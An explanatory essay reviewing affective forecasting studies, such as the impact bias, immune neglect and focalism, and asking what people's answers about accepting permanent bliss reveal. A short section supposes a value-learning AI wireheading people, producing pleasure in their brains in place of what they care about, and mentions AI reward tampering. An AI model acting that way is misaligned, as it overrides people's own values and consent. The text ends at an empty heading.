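# Affective forecasting errors and judgments about permanent bliss

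## What affective forecasting is, and the question of permanent bliss

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. A person makes an affective forecast when she turns down a job because she expects the commute to make her miserable, or when she expects to enjoy the opera more than an evening of television. Psychologists have tested such predictions since about 1990, and their results bear on a question from philosophy. Suppose a person could enter a safe, permanent state of intense pleasure, and she says whether she would accept it. How much can we learn from her answer about how the state would feel, or about whether it would be good for her?

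Someone offered permanent bliss may decide by imagining whether it would be dull or glorious, in which case it matters how well people forecast their feelings. But she may also grant that it would feel wonderful and refuse because she wants other things from life. An error in her forecast would then not affect her reason for refusing.

### The four parts of a forecast

Wilson and Gilbert, psychologists who ran many of the early experiments, gave the standard breakdown of affective forecasts in their long review *Affective Forecasting* (2003). A full forecast covers whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant (its valence), which emotions it will involve, how intense it will be and how long it will last.

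People usually predict the valence of an event correctly, meaning whether it will feel good or bad. In one of the experiments that Wilson and Gilbert describe, college students competed against a student of their own sex for a hypothetical date. Every student asked to make a prediction expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and the students who won were, on average, in a better mood than those who lost. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, a review for the Happier Lives Institute, considers people so accurate at this that there is nothing to discuss. Wilson and Gilbert allow for exceptions, such as someone who looks forward to a first roller coaster ride and hates it, and they expect people to predict better when they have experience of the kind of event in question. Nobody has experience of permanent bliss, but its description does specify its valence.

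People have more trouble predicting specific emotions when the situation is complicated. Woodzicka and LaFrance asked a group of women how they would react to sexually harassing questions in a job interview. Most predicted anger, and 28 percent said they would confront the interviewer or leave. The researchers then gave other women a real interview with the same questions. Those women mostly felt fear, and none confronted the interviewer or left. The women making predictions had imagined a scene in which speaking up was easy, so they had in effect predicted their feelings about a different event.

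The best-known affective forecasting errors concern intensity and duration, above all the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Wilson and Gilbert treat an emotional reaction as a curve that rises after the event, peaks and falls back towards the person's usual level. A forecaster can misjudge any part of this curve. College football fans, for example, overestimated how happy they would be the day after a win. They may have expected too much joy at the final whistle, or they may have predicted that joy correctly but underestimated how fast it would fade, and a single measurement the next day can't distinguish these errors. The difference matters for permanent bliss, because a person who misjudges only how quickly feelings fade may make no mistake about a state that never fades.

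### How researchers check a forecast

In a typical study, researchers ask forecasters how they would feel if something happened, and ask experiencers, who go through it, how they do feel. Both answer on the same scale, and the researchers compare the ratings. In the dating game, the forecasters and experiencers were different people, and the experiencers won or lost at random. In other studies, the same people predict first and report later.

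In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla are about to start new jobs, and each predicts how happy they will be six weeks in, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ana predicts 88, Ben 74 and Carla 60. Six weeks later they report 70, 61 and 52.

Absolute accuracy is how close a forecast comes to the level felt. Ana overestimated her happiness by 18 points, Ben by 13 and Carla by 8, an average of 13, so all three forecast badly by this standard. Relative accuracy is how well forecasts and reports correlate. The correlation here is a perfect 1, because the three fall in the same order on both, from Ana as the happiest to Carla as the least happy, and the gaps between their forecasts are proportional to the gaps between their reports.

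A group's forecasts can be right on average even when its members forecast badly. If the reports were instead 60 for Ana, 74 for Ben and 88 for Carla, the average forecast and the average report would both be 74, and a researcher who looked only at averages would see no bias. Yet Ana and Carla would each be off by 28 points, and the correlation between forecasts and reports would be −1.

Relative accuracy can also be measured within one person over time. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who expected a better day than usual had one, and whether people who expected to feel better than others did.

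The kind of accuracy that matters depends on what the forecast is for. The psychologist Samuel Gosling gives an example in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* An HIV clinic knows that its clients tend to be less upset by a positive result than they expected. Their forecasts are too gloomy in absolute terms, but the clinic can still use them to identify and prepare the people who will take the news worst. Similarly, if Ana overrates two jobs by 15 points each, she still picks the better one. She can go wrong when she overrates one job more than the other, or when she has to weigh the gain against a loss, such as moving away from her family. Choosing permanent bliss would mean giving up everything else in one's life, so a forecast that showed only that it would be pleasant would settle little.

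Loewenstein and Schkade (1997), in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, an early review of the field, describe what can distort comparisons of forecast and actual feelings. They think the best design is typically to follow the same people over time, but the meaning of the scale may shift. For example, a new parent who has discovered real exhaustion may no longer mean by "very unhappy" what she meant a year before. Making a forecast can also change the later feeling, and some people may repeat their old prediction rather than work out how they feel. Using separate groups of forecasters and experiencers avoids these problems, but then no individual supplies both numbers, so the researcher cannot calculate anyone's personal error or the correlation between forecasts and feelings. Loewenstein and Schkade suggest combining the designs, with half the participants making forecasts and all of them reporting their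 feelings.

They also raise a problem that no way of grouping participants can remove. A woman may predict that her happiness as a parent will be 70, report 70 once she is a parent, and still feel that she had no idea what it would be like. A study by Read and Loewenstein shows how this can matter. They asked people to rate the pain of holding a hand in ice water, then offered them $1, $3 or $5 to do it for one, three or five minutes. Some had just tried the water, some had tried it a week earlier and some never had. The three groups' pain ratings did not differ significantly, but people who had never tried the water were significantly more willing to take the money. This is only one study of cold water, but it suggests that a person can rate a feeling about correctly without understanding it well enough to base a choice on it. A person who marks permanent bliss as "extremely pleasant" on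 a questionnaire could be in that position.

### Choosing and feeling

Economists use "utility" to mean the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, whereas Jeremy Bentham used it to mean pleasure and pain. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) keep both meanings but distinguish decision utility, which a person's choices reveal, from experienced utility, which is how the outcome feels. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. They have equal decision utility, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

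Predicted utility, a person's belief about how an outcome will feel, comes between the two and is the same thing as an affective forecast. The amnesiac chooses badly because his forecast is wrong. Kahneman and colleagues think people with normal memories are more like him than economists usually assume. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer than necessary for half of them. The extra minute added to their total discomfort, though for many it was less painful than what came before. Looking back, the patients who got it rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

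Loewenstein and Schkade credit Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell with the first study explicitly designed to examine predictions of feelings. *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) reported the study and distinguished between decision, experienced and predicted utility. Participants ate a portion of ice cream or plain yogurt on eight consecutive days while listening to music. They predicted at the start how their liking would change, then rated each session. The ice cream eaters correctly expected to tire of it. The yogurt eaters also expected to like it less, but they came to like it more, or at least to mind it less. The correlation between each person's predicted and actual change was close to zero, so relative accuracy was poor too, even over a few days with ordinary food.

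Experienced utility can also be added up over a life. Kahneman and colleagues prove that the total utility of a stretch of time is the integral of momentary utility over time if neutral moments add nothing, more pleasure at any moment never makes the stretch worse, and differences in momentary pleasure are meaningful quantities. Their model gives a minute the same weight whenever it occurs. A state that holds steady at level *u* for *T* years has a total of *u* × *T*. For permanent bliss, *u* is high and *T* is the rest of a lifetime, so hardly any ordinary life could match its total.

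That does not prove that everyone should accept permanent bliss. Kahneman and colleagues say they do not endorse Bentham's view of pleasure and pain as the sovereign masters of human action. Their sum applies only where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, and people who refuse bliss tend to dispute whether it is the standard for a whole life. Kahneman and colleagues also do not recommend overruling people who choose against their own pleasure. They think that the value of freedom, and the risk that those in power would abuse the power to overrule people, make a better case for leaving people alone than the assumption that everyone knows what is good for them.

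### What the option contains

Permanent bliss is a lifelong state of intense pleasure that is safe, does not fade and cannot be left. Because it is safe, no illness or breakdown cuts it short. Because it does not fade, it excludes hedonic adaptation, the weakening of a feeling as one gets used to its cause. These first two conditions rule out some common replies. For example, a person who says that she would be bored within a month is forecasting a different state, one that wears off. The lack of an exit, however, makes the option worse for anyone who might be mistaken about it, and it rules out a trial week.

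Permanent bliss means that the person really does feel pleasure all the time. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* describes experiments in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains by pressing a button, and some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. The rats may not have been in ecstasy, because it is possible to want something without liking it. According to *Are wireheads happy?*, an essay on that difference, a person with such an implant might not be happy and might just want very badly to keep the current on. In Kahneman's terms, the button would have enormous decision utility and perhaps little experienced utility. It would then offer compulsion rather than bliss, and refusing it would need no explanation.

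Permanent bliss is also pure pleasure with no accompanying story, which makes it different from a pleasant simulated life. In Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, a device gives a person a lifetime of any experiences they want, none of them real. Those experiences could include friendships, difficult work and the occasional bad day. Someone might refuse the machine because its friends do not exist, and refuse pure pleasure because it includes no friends at all. A simulated life also consists of things people have already felt or can picture, but most people's closest comparison for decades of unbroken pleasure is moments of pleasure that ended. So whether someone would accept one option is weak evidence of whether they would accept the other.

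### Why a value learner would have only forecasts to go on

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or ratings, and acts on the result. Wireheading here means producing pleasure directly in people's brains in place of the things they care about, as an AI with the bare goal of making humans happy might do. (AI researchers also use the word for a machine that tampers with its own reward signal, which is a separate problem.)

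With most goods, a value learner could check people's forecasts against their later experience. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes the conventional way to align AI systems as a two-step process in which people specify or demonstrate their goals, then judge whether the system has met them and correct it. The yogurt eaters' forecasts would have misled a learner on the first day, but their reports would have corrected it by the eighth. If a learner couldn't make this check, it could use surrogate reports, which come from people already in the situation.

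Neither source exists for permanent bliss. Nobody has lived in such a state, so nobody can report from it or choose it again after trying it. The learner has only what people say or choose from outside the state, and so far as their answers concern how it would feel, they are affective forecasts. The learner could put one person into the state and ask, but because the state is permanent, the learner would already have acted on that person before getting an answer.

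## The view that people overestimate how much events will affect them

Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have gathered much of the evidence for the impact bias. Most people believe that losing a job or a partner would make them miserable for a long time, and that a great success would keep them happy for a long time. According to Gilbert and Wilson, people are often wrong about both, and the error is larger for misery. Their early papers call this error the durability bias because they focus on how long feelings last.

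Much of their case comes from one paper, *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), which reported six studies with more than a thousand participants. Three tested whether people overestimate how much events in their own lives will affect them. In the other three, the researchers staged small upsets in a laboratory to find out whether people make this error because they overlook their own ability to recover.

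### Breakups, tenure and an election

In the first study, 532 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin filled in questionnaires at the start of the autumn term. The 194 who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and the researchers compared these predictions with the reports of 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months. The 334 single students also predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship, and the researchers compared these predictions with the reports of students who had recently started one.

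The second study covered the same university's College of Liberal Arts. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in each of the ten years after the university granted or refused them tenure, a permanent post. Sixty-seven people who had received a tenure decision in the previous ten years reported how happy they were.

For the third study, a researcher stopped 57 voters as they left a campus polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas. The voters predicted how happy they would be a month later if George W. Bush won and if Ann Richards won. Bush won, and a month later the researchers reached 25 of the voters by telephone.

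In all three studies, people rated how happy they were in general on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

| Event | Time since the event | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a relationship | 2 months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Start of a relationship | 6 months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure refused | 1 to 5 years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted | 1 to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused | 6 to 10 years | 4.97 | 5.23 |
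| Tenure granted | 6 to 10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Own candidate lost | 1 month | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Own candidate won | 1 month | 4.90 | 4.40 |

Students who had recently been through a breakup were about as happy as those who never had, who rated their present happiness at 5.27 on average. Assistant professors expected that, in the first five years after the decision, people who got tenure would be about two and a half points happier than people who were denied it. The actual gap was about half a point and was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that tenure makes no difference, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge, because only seven respondents had been denied tenure within the past five years. There is somewhat better evidence that the forecasts were too gloomy, since assistant professors predicted a happiness of 3.42 after being denied tenure and those who had been denied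 it reported 4.71, a significant difference even with so few people.

Selection could explain some of these results. The students who had never had a breakup may have avoided one because they would take it hardest. The professors who dreaded failure most may have worked hardest and got tenure, so that the people who failed were the ones who minded least. The election study avoids this problem because the same people made the forecast and reported the feeling, and none of them could decide the result. Richards's supporters rated their happiness at 5.00 before the vote and expected to be about a point less happy after a defeat, but they ended up slightly happier than before.

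Their opinion of Bush had also improved. Before the vote, they rated how good a governor he would be at 2.93 out of 7, and they expected to give the same rating a month after he won. When the time came, they rated him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his record as governor could not explain the increase.

### Immune neglect

Gilbert and colleagues think the voters had made the best of a result they were stuck with, and that people do this after most bad events. Suppose a woman's fiancé breaks off their engagement. Her hurt leads her to see him differently, and within weeks she believes he was never right for her and feels better. Gilbert and Wilson call such habits the psychological immune system. They include making excuses for failures, remembering successes and finding reasons not to have wanted what one didn't get.

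This works only if the woman doesn't notice she is doing it. If a friend reminds her of the 47 love sonnets she wrote to the man, she can no longer believe that she never cared, and the hurt returns. But if she doesn't notice how she recovered, she will imagine the hurt and leave out the recovery when she predicts how she would feel after another loss, an error called immune neglect.

Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people neglect their own recovery when they predict their feelings. They staged the same bad event in two versions, one easy to explain away and one hard. People who take their recovery into account should expect to feel better in the easy version, while people who neglect it should predict the same distress in both.

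In one test, 73 students believed that researchers had sorted them into three personality types, which written profiles portrayed as ordinary, good and extraordinary. Half predicted how happy they would be five minutes after learning that they were the ordinary type. The others received that result and rated their happiness five minutes later. Some students believed that a computer program had made the judgment, and the rest believed that two experienced clinicians had agreed on it.

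For students with a high opinion of themselves, "ordinary" was bad news. On a seven-point scale, where higher is happier, they predicted 3.40 if the judgment came from the computer and 4.36 if it came from the clinicians, a nonsignificant difference. Those who got the news reported 5.31 when it came from the computer and 3.80 when it came from the clinicians. They therefore overestimated their distress by nearly two points, but only when they could dismiss the source. Students with a low opinion of themselves, who tended to expect the result, predicted and felt much the same whoever had judged them. The groups were very small. Only five students with a high opinion of themselves heard the bad news from the clinicians, and the difference between the two sources just missed significance.

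In another test, women at the University of Virginia read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when his playpen collapsed. In one version, the parents had bought the playpen for a dollar at a garage sale, and the babysitter had left the child for an hour to watch soap operas. In the other, nobody had done anything wrong. Gilbert and colleagues reasoned that readers who can blame someone for a tragedy feel better because they can still believe that the world is fair and controllable. Women who saw only summaries expected the stories to raise their fear and worry by 2.21 points on a nine-point scale if someone was to blame and by 2.42 if nobody was. Among women who read a full story, the increases were 0.12 and 1.34. But in the version with careless adults, the baby was also severely brain-damaged and had only two or three years to live, so some readers may have been less upset for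 that reason.

The job study is the cleanest of the three. Ninety-one women applied for a small paid job testing products by answering questions into a microphone. Half believed that one business student would decide, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The rest believed that three business students would listen to answers to relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently agreed that she was unfit. Every applicant got a rejection letter. About half of the women had first predicted how they would feel immediately after a rejection and ten minutes later.

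The women who made forecasts expected their happiness to drop by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and to still be about 2 points down ten minutes later, whether a single student or a fair panel rejected them. Their happiness actually dropped by less than a point at first. Ten minutes later, the women rejected by the single student were as happy as when they arrived, while those rejected by the fair panel were 1.26 points less happy. The women who made no forecasts reported similar feelings, so forecasting had not changed the reaction.

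People could also make these errors because they misjudge what the event will be like. Someone who predicts how she would feel after "a breakup" may picture a worse one than she later has, and Gilbert and colleagues allow that this probably happened in the first study. They designed the laboratory studies to rule it out. The students knew exactly what the personality profiles said, and the women knew what it meant not to get the job. Too little time also passed for other events to distract them. Other mistakes could still have made the forecasts too gloomy overall. People may hold wrong beliefs about how much rejection hurts, exaggerate the pain to motivate themselves, or imagine their first reaction and adjust too little for the passage of time. But none of these explains why forecasters ignored whether they would have an excuse, when having one made so much difference to how people later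 felt.

This argument depends on the pattern across conditions, and the statistical support for that pattern was weak in each study. In the job study, for example, the planned comparison between the fair and unfair panels was significant after ten minutes, but the overall test of whether forecasts and feelings followed different patterns was not. The results were in the same direction in three studies with different upsets, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

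The participants may also have understated how bad they felt to look tough. Gilbert and colleagues reply that people who wanted to look tough would not have predicted that they would be upset. They also point out that the women in the job study admitted to feeling bad straight after the rejection.

### Focalism

Immune neglect cannot explain why people overestimate the effects of good events, since nobody tries to recover from those. Gilbert and Wilson explain this mainly by focalism, which is thinking only of the event in question and forgetting everything else that will fill one's life. An assistant professor who imagines getting tenure does not also imagine the chapter she still has to write, or the car that needs a new battery. When she gets tenure, those things take up her attention and the news affects her less than she expected. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman independently described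 a very similar error, which they called the focusing illusion.

If focalism causes the error, people should forecast better after they have thought about the rest of their lives. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Focalism*. A month or two before the 1995 college football game between the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, 88 fans from the two universities predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win and after a loss. About half had first filled in a diary for a day shortly after the game, which they took to be an unrelated questionnaire. These fans estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class, studying and seeing friends, and then wrote down what they would be doing each hour.

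Both groups made similar predictions about how they would feel right after the game. The fans who had filled in the diary expected the result to affect their happiness less over the next three days than the other group did, and they also expected to think about the game less.

The researchers then followed 263 students at the same two universities through part of the 1997 season, asking them on Mondays or Tuesdays how happy they actually were. On a nine-point scale, Virginia's fans were 0.13 points above their starting level after a defeat and 0.04 points below it after a win. When Virginia beat Virginia Tech, the winning fans were not significantly happier than the losing fans. Some of the students also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only three of the 283 items mentioned Saturday's game.

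In a third study, the same people made predictions and later reported how they felt. Two months before Virginia's 1996 game against the University of North Carolina, 27 Virginia fans predicted how happy they would be the day after a win, some of them after filling in the diary. Virginia won, and the next evening the fans rated their general happiness on a questionnaire that had not yet mentioned the game. Those who had not filled in the diary had predicted that they would be 1.43 points happier than usual, but they were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Those who had filled it in had predicted a rise of 0.08 points, but they were 0.54 points less happy than usual. The diary removed most of the error. The sample was very small, and the simplest test of whether the diary made forecasts more accurate fell just short of significance (p = .10), but a test of the exact pattern the researchers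 had predicted was significant.

The diary could have worked in two ways. Fans might have realised that other activities would take their minds off the game, or they might have expected the feelings from those activities to cancel out their feelings about the game, as when a dull evening of homework spoils the pleasure of a win. Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine an accident that killed a crew of astronauts. Some first filled in a diary that mixed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, and others filled in one with only neutral activities, such as cooking. Both diaries made the forecasts less extreme by about the same amount. Cooking produces no strong feeling that could cancel out grief, so Wilson and colleagues concluded that people expected to be distracted.

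*Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* (Hoerger, Quirk and colleagues, 2010) discusses a rival explanation from Nick Sevdalis and Nigel Harvey. In their experiments, solving anagrams also made people's emotional forecasts less extreme, though anagrams give people no information about their week. Sevdalis and Harvey concluded that any demanding task uses up the mental capacity people need to exaggerate their forecasts. Hoerger and colleagues compared the two explanations using 57 Michigan State University students who had made forecasts about the 2004 presidential election, half of them after a diary task. The diary made forecasts more accurate, particularly among students who were most distracted by other things in their lives, as Wilson and colleagues would expect. Some students with a larger working memory made bigger errors, so the anagram explanation may be partly right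 too.

Wilson and colleagues warn that the diary may do little to improve forecasts about life-changing events. Someone who imagines winning the lottery or being paralysed in an accident may still think only about that event, however many hours of studying she writes down.

They also addressed an early version of the objection that the impact bias is an artifact of the questions researchers ask. Fans asked how happy they will be after a game may take the question to mean how happy they will be whenever they think about the game. Their predictions could then be right but seem wrong when compared with their general happiness. To check, the researchers asked 15 students how often they would be in good and bad moods after the 1998 game between Virginia and Virginia Tech. Virginia won, and the students were in good moods less often, and in bad moods more often, than they had predicted.

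### Choices that cannot be undone

If people recover by changing how they see an outcome, they should do so most when they cannot change the outcome itself. Someone bored by a blind date can avoid seeing him again, while someone bored by her husband may decide that he is dull but kind. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether people grow fonder of things they are stuck with and whether they expect to.

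In one experiment, Harvard students took a photography course. Each student took 12 pictures of things that mattered to them at Harvard and printed their two favourites in a darkroom. The experimenter then said that the project had to keep one of the prints and send it to England. Some students learned that the print would be sent immediately and that their choice was final. The others had several days to change their minds, and the experimenter promised to phone them before posting it.

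One group of students predicted how much they would prefer the print they had kept over the one they had given up, and they expected that being able to swap would make no difference. Other students simply lived with their choice. Over the next few days, those whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other, than those who could still swap. Only one student in the study actually swapped. The difference was still there about a week and a half after the darkroom session, when nobody could swap any longer, though by then it was only marginally significant. The students also didn't notice the effect, since those who could swap and those who couldn't were equally content with the terms they had been given.

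Students who knew that their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore repeated the test with art posters, and waited until students had chosen a poster to tell them whether they could exchange it. Each student ranked nine posters, then chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, but those who could exchange it did not. Again, the forecasters expected no change in either case.

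Gilbert and Ebert then described the two versions of the poster study to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. About 66 percent chose the version that allowed exchanges, in which students had ended up less satisfied. Gilbert and Ebert compare this choice to paying extra at a shop that accepts returns. They add that the option to change one's mind is still valuable when people know little about what they are choosing and could make a dreadful mistake.

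Many people would see being unable to leave as a drawback of permanent bliss. Gilbert and Ebert's results suggest that these people may overrate the option to leave and fail to foresee that they would stop wanting it. But the students in the study were choosing between two things they already liked and could look at before deciding. Nobody can try permanent bliss first, so it is closer to the case in which Gilbert and Ebert think the option to change one's mind is worth having.

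### Why people do not learn from their errors

Most adults have been through disappointments, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest several reasons why they don't notice that they get over them. People seldom make a forecast precise enough to prove wrong. Someone buying a car, for example, doesn't predict exactly how happy it will make them. When people do notice that something was less awful than they had feared, they usually draw a narrow lesson. After riding a roller coaster, a man concludes that it was lower than it looked, rather than that he copes with frightening things better than he expects.

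People also avoid things they expect to hate, so they rarely find out when they are wrong. The psychologist Stanley Rachman and his colleagues studied people with claustrophobia, who tend to overestimate how frightened they will be in a small enclosed space. When participants repeatedly predicted their fear and then entered such a space, their predictions became more accurate within a few trials. Outside the laboratory, people with claustrophobia avoid such spaces and continue to believe that they would be terrified.

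Memory makes the problem worse, because people can misremember either how they felt or what they predicted. After the 2000 presidential election, supporters of Bush and Gore remembered feelings as extreme as those they had forecast, although their actual feelings had been much milder. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, found that people also remember their forecasts as milder than they were. Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, students used a seven-point scale to predict their general happiness five days after a defeat for their team. The 19 students who supported the losing Philadelphia Eagles and cared about the result predicted an average of 3.95. Five days after the game they reported 4.89 but remembered predicting 4.47, which made their error seem less than half its actual size.

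The same thing happened after the 2008 presidential election, which mattered more to the people involved. Meyvis and colleagues surveyed a national panel a week before the vote and again a week after it. In the first survey, 73 John McCain supporters predicted how they would feel about a Barack Obama victory, averaging 1.89 on a nine-point scale. A week after Obama won, they reported an average of 2.73 and remembered predicting 2.44. This time the question was about the result itself, so the election was on their minds both when they predicted their feelings and when they reported them. They still expected to feel worse than they did.

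Both kinds of false memory keep people from noticing the gap between what they forecast and what they felt. A person who misremembers the feeling believes that the event was as bad as she expected, and a person who misremembers the forecast believes that she always knew it would be bearable, so neither has any reason to predict differently next time. Meyvis and colleagues tested whether this prevents learning. In a study of an important purchase, people who remembered their forecasts more accurately were more likely to correct the next one. In a study where people ate candies, those reminded of their original forecasts learned more from the experience.

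Remembering past experiences accurately may not be enough to correct people's predictions. In an experiment by Nathan Novemsky and Rebecca Ratner, people expected to enjoy a jellybean more or less depending on the flavour they had eaten just before. The earlier flavour made no difference, and participants remembered this correctly, but they still predicted that an earlier ice cream would change how much they enjoyed the next one.

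### Good events and bad events

Gilbert and Wilson's evidence is much stronger for bad events than for good ones. Gilbert and colleagues pooled the results of their studies of relationships, tenure and the election, and measured the size of the bias on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1. It was between .38 and .41 for bad events, depending on the method of calculation, and between .02 and .12 for good events. The single students predicted almost exactly how happy a relationship would make them. The assistant professors overestimated how happy they would be in the first five years after getting tenure, but only by about half as much as they overestimated how unhappy they would be if they were denied it.

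Immune neglect would lead people to overestimate the effects of bad events more than those of good ones, because people defend themselves only against bad feelings. But the difference may have other causes. The bad events may have been more extreme than the good ones, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People also seek out what they expect to enjoy, so they have more chances to learn that pleasures are shorter than they hoped.

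There is clearer evidence of overestimation for some good events. The Virginia fans who had not filled in the diary thought a win would make them happier the next day, but it did not. Democrats expected to be much happier in the week after Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996, but were no happier than before. Wilson and Gilbert also describe a study of students whose university assigned them to dormitories at random. The students expected a desirable dormitory to make them much happier a year later than an undesirable one, but the two groups turned out to be almost equally happy. Hoerger and colleagues, reviewing the field, conclude that the bias occurs for both good and distressing events, including holidays, prize money and course grades, but is somewhat greater for distressing ones.

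Focalism applies to good events as much as to bad ones, and the football diary also made forecasts about wins more modest. When fans predicted how they would feel right after the game, the diary lowered their expected joy at a win but did not change their expected gloom at a defeat. Wilson and colleagues suggest this is because people think it is easier to spoil a good mood than to lift a bad one.

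In a 2005 review, Wilson and Gilbert add a second cause that applies to pleasure. When something surprising happens, people pay attention to it, react emotionally and then look for an explanation. Once they have one, the event seems ordinary and they feel it less. A student who gets an unexpected A is overjoyed until she has worked out why she got it. In one experiment, researchers gave students in a library cards with a dollar coin attached. The text made the gift easy to explain on some cards and hard to explain on others. Five minutes later, the students with the puzzling cards were in a better mood. Other students, asked to predict the effect, expected the easily explained gift to make them happier.

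Permanent bliss is a good event that comes with large losses, so an answer about it may depend on forecasts of both good and bad feelings. If a woman refuses because she expects to feel trapped or to miss her friends, she is predicting bad feelings, which people overestimate most reliably. People overestimate good feelings less consistently, including the kind a man predicts when he accepts because bliss would feel wonderful. Gilbert and Wilson propose two causes of overestimation for good events, and both concern pleasures that fade, either because people turn their attention to other things or because they get used to what happened.

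## The view that forecasts are better than that, and err in both directions

Other psychologists think these studies make people look worse at forecasting than they are. They agree that participants usually predicted stronger feelings than they later reported, but they attribute part of the gap to the questions the researchers asked. They also find that people predict how strongly they will feel about an event much better than how often they will have those feelings, and they point to cases in which people underestimate their feelings.

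### What "in general" means to the person answering

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, distinguish feeling something about an event from feeling that way in general. They cite a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. People's day-to-day feelings had not changed, but when the researchers asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

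According to Levine and colleagues, people in most forecasting studies predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers then measure how they feel in general. For example, a researcher asks an assistant professor to imagine that the university has refused her tenure, and then asks how happy she will be in general a year later. Because she has just pictured the refusal, she takes the question to mean how she will feel about it. A year later, the researcher asks how happy she is in general these days and doesn't mention tenure. Her two answers can differ greatly even if she predicted her feelings about the refusal perfectly.

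Misreading the question is different from focalism, in which someone understands the question but wrongly expects the event to dominate her mood. Someone who misreads the question may correctly answer the one she thinks she heard. Wilson and colleagues had checked for misreading among football fans, but with only 15 students.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by varying the question. Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, they asked 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain to predict, on a nine-point scale, how happy they would be just after an Obama victory. Half predicted their happiness "in general" and half their happiness about Obama's election. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, and McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

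In the three days after Obama won, the researchers again asked half the students how happy they were in general and half how they felt about the result. Students who reported their general happiness seemed to have exaggerated how much the result would affect them. McCain's supporters were happier than they had forecast by 1.44 standard deviations, and Obama's supporters were less happy than they had forecast by 0.48. (Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) Among students who reported their feelings about the result, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between forecasts and reports was .89 among these students and .30 among those who reported their general happiness.

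A correlation of .89 is very high for a feeling. A student who says she is happy about a president's election may partly be stating a political opinion, which would hardly change in three weeks. Levine and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking students to report the emotion they were feeling at that moment.

They also asked 200 other students to imagine that their candidate had won the next election. About half predicted their happiness in general, then chose between two descriptions of what they thought the question meant. Seventy-five percent thought it meant how happy they would feel when the election came to mind, and the rest thought it meant how happy they would feel most of the day. With a second pair of descriptions, 81 percent chose the one about the election. Students who read the question this way predicted more happiness.

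Another study tested whether clearer questions reduce the error. Two weeks before a midterm exam, 181 psychology students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after getting a lower grade than they expected, the grade they expected or a higher one. About half first answered two extra questions, on how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Students who had just predicted their feelings about the grade were unlikely to think that the question about general happiness asked for the same thing.

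Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Sixty percent had expected some kind of A, and 18 percent got one. Of the disappointed students, those who had answered only the usual question predicted a general happiness of 4.42 on a nine-point scale and reported 6.36. Those who had also answered the extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so their error was about a third as large. Their predictions of how happy they would be about the grade itself were also close on average, at 4.34 predicted and 4.04 reported. But the correlation between predicted and reported happiness about the grade, across all outcomes, was only .31. Levine and colleagues suggest that the correlation was low because "lower than expected" covered everything from a slightly worse grade to a failure.

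In a final experiment, 163 students made the same forecast for a disappointing grade and then said how they had read the question. Of those who got the usual question, 63 percent thought it was about the grade when they chose from one pair of descriptions, and 57 percent when they chose from another. The extra questions cut these figures to 39 and 32 percent. They also raised the average forecast by 1.46 points, but only about 0.14 points of this was explained by how students said they had read the question, so the extra questions may have done more than clear up a misunderstanding.

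Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated the intensity of their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations. The overestimate was largest, at 0.80, in studies that asked about feelings in general after a delay, which included all six studies in *Immune Neglect* and the football studies. It was 0.37 in studies that asked about feelings about the event after a delay. When researchers asked immediately after the event, it was 0.16 for feelings in general and −0.01 for feelings about the event. Of these four averages, only 0.80 was significantly different from zero.

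### Wilson and Gilbert's reply

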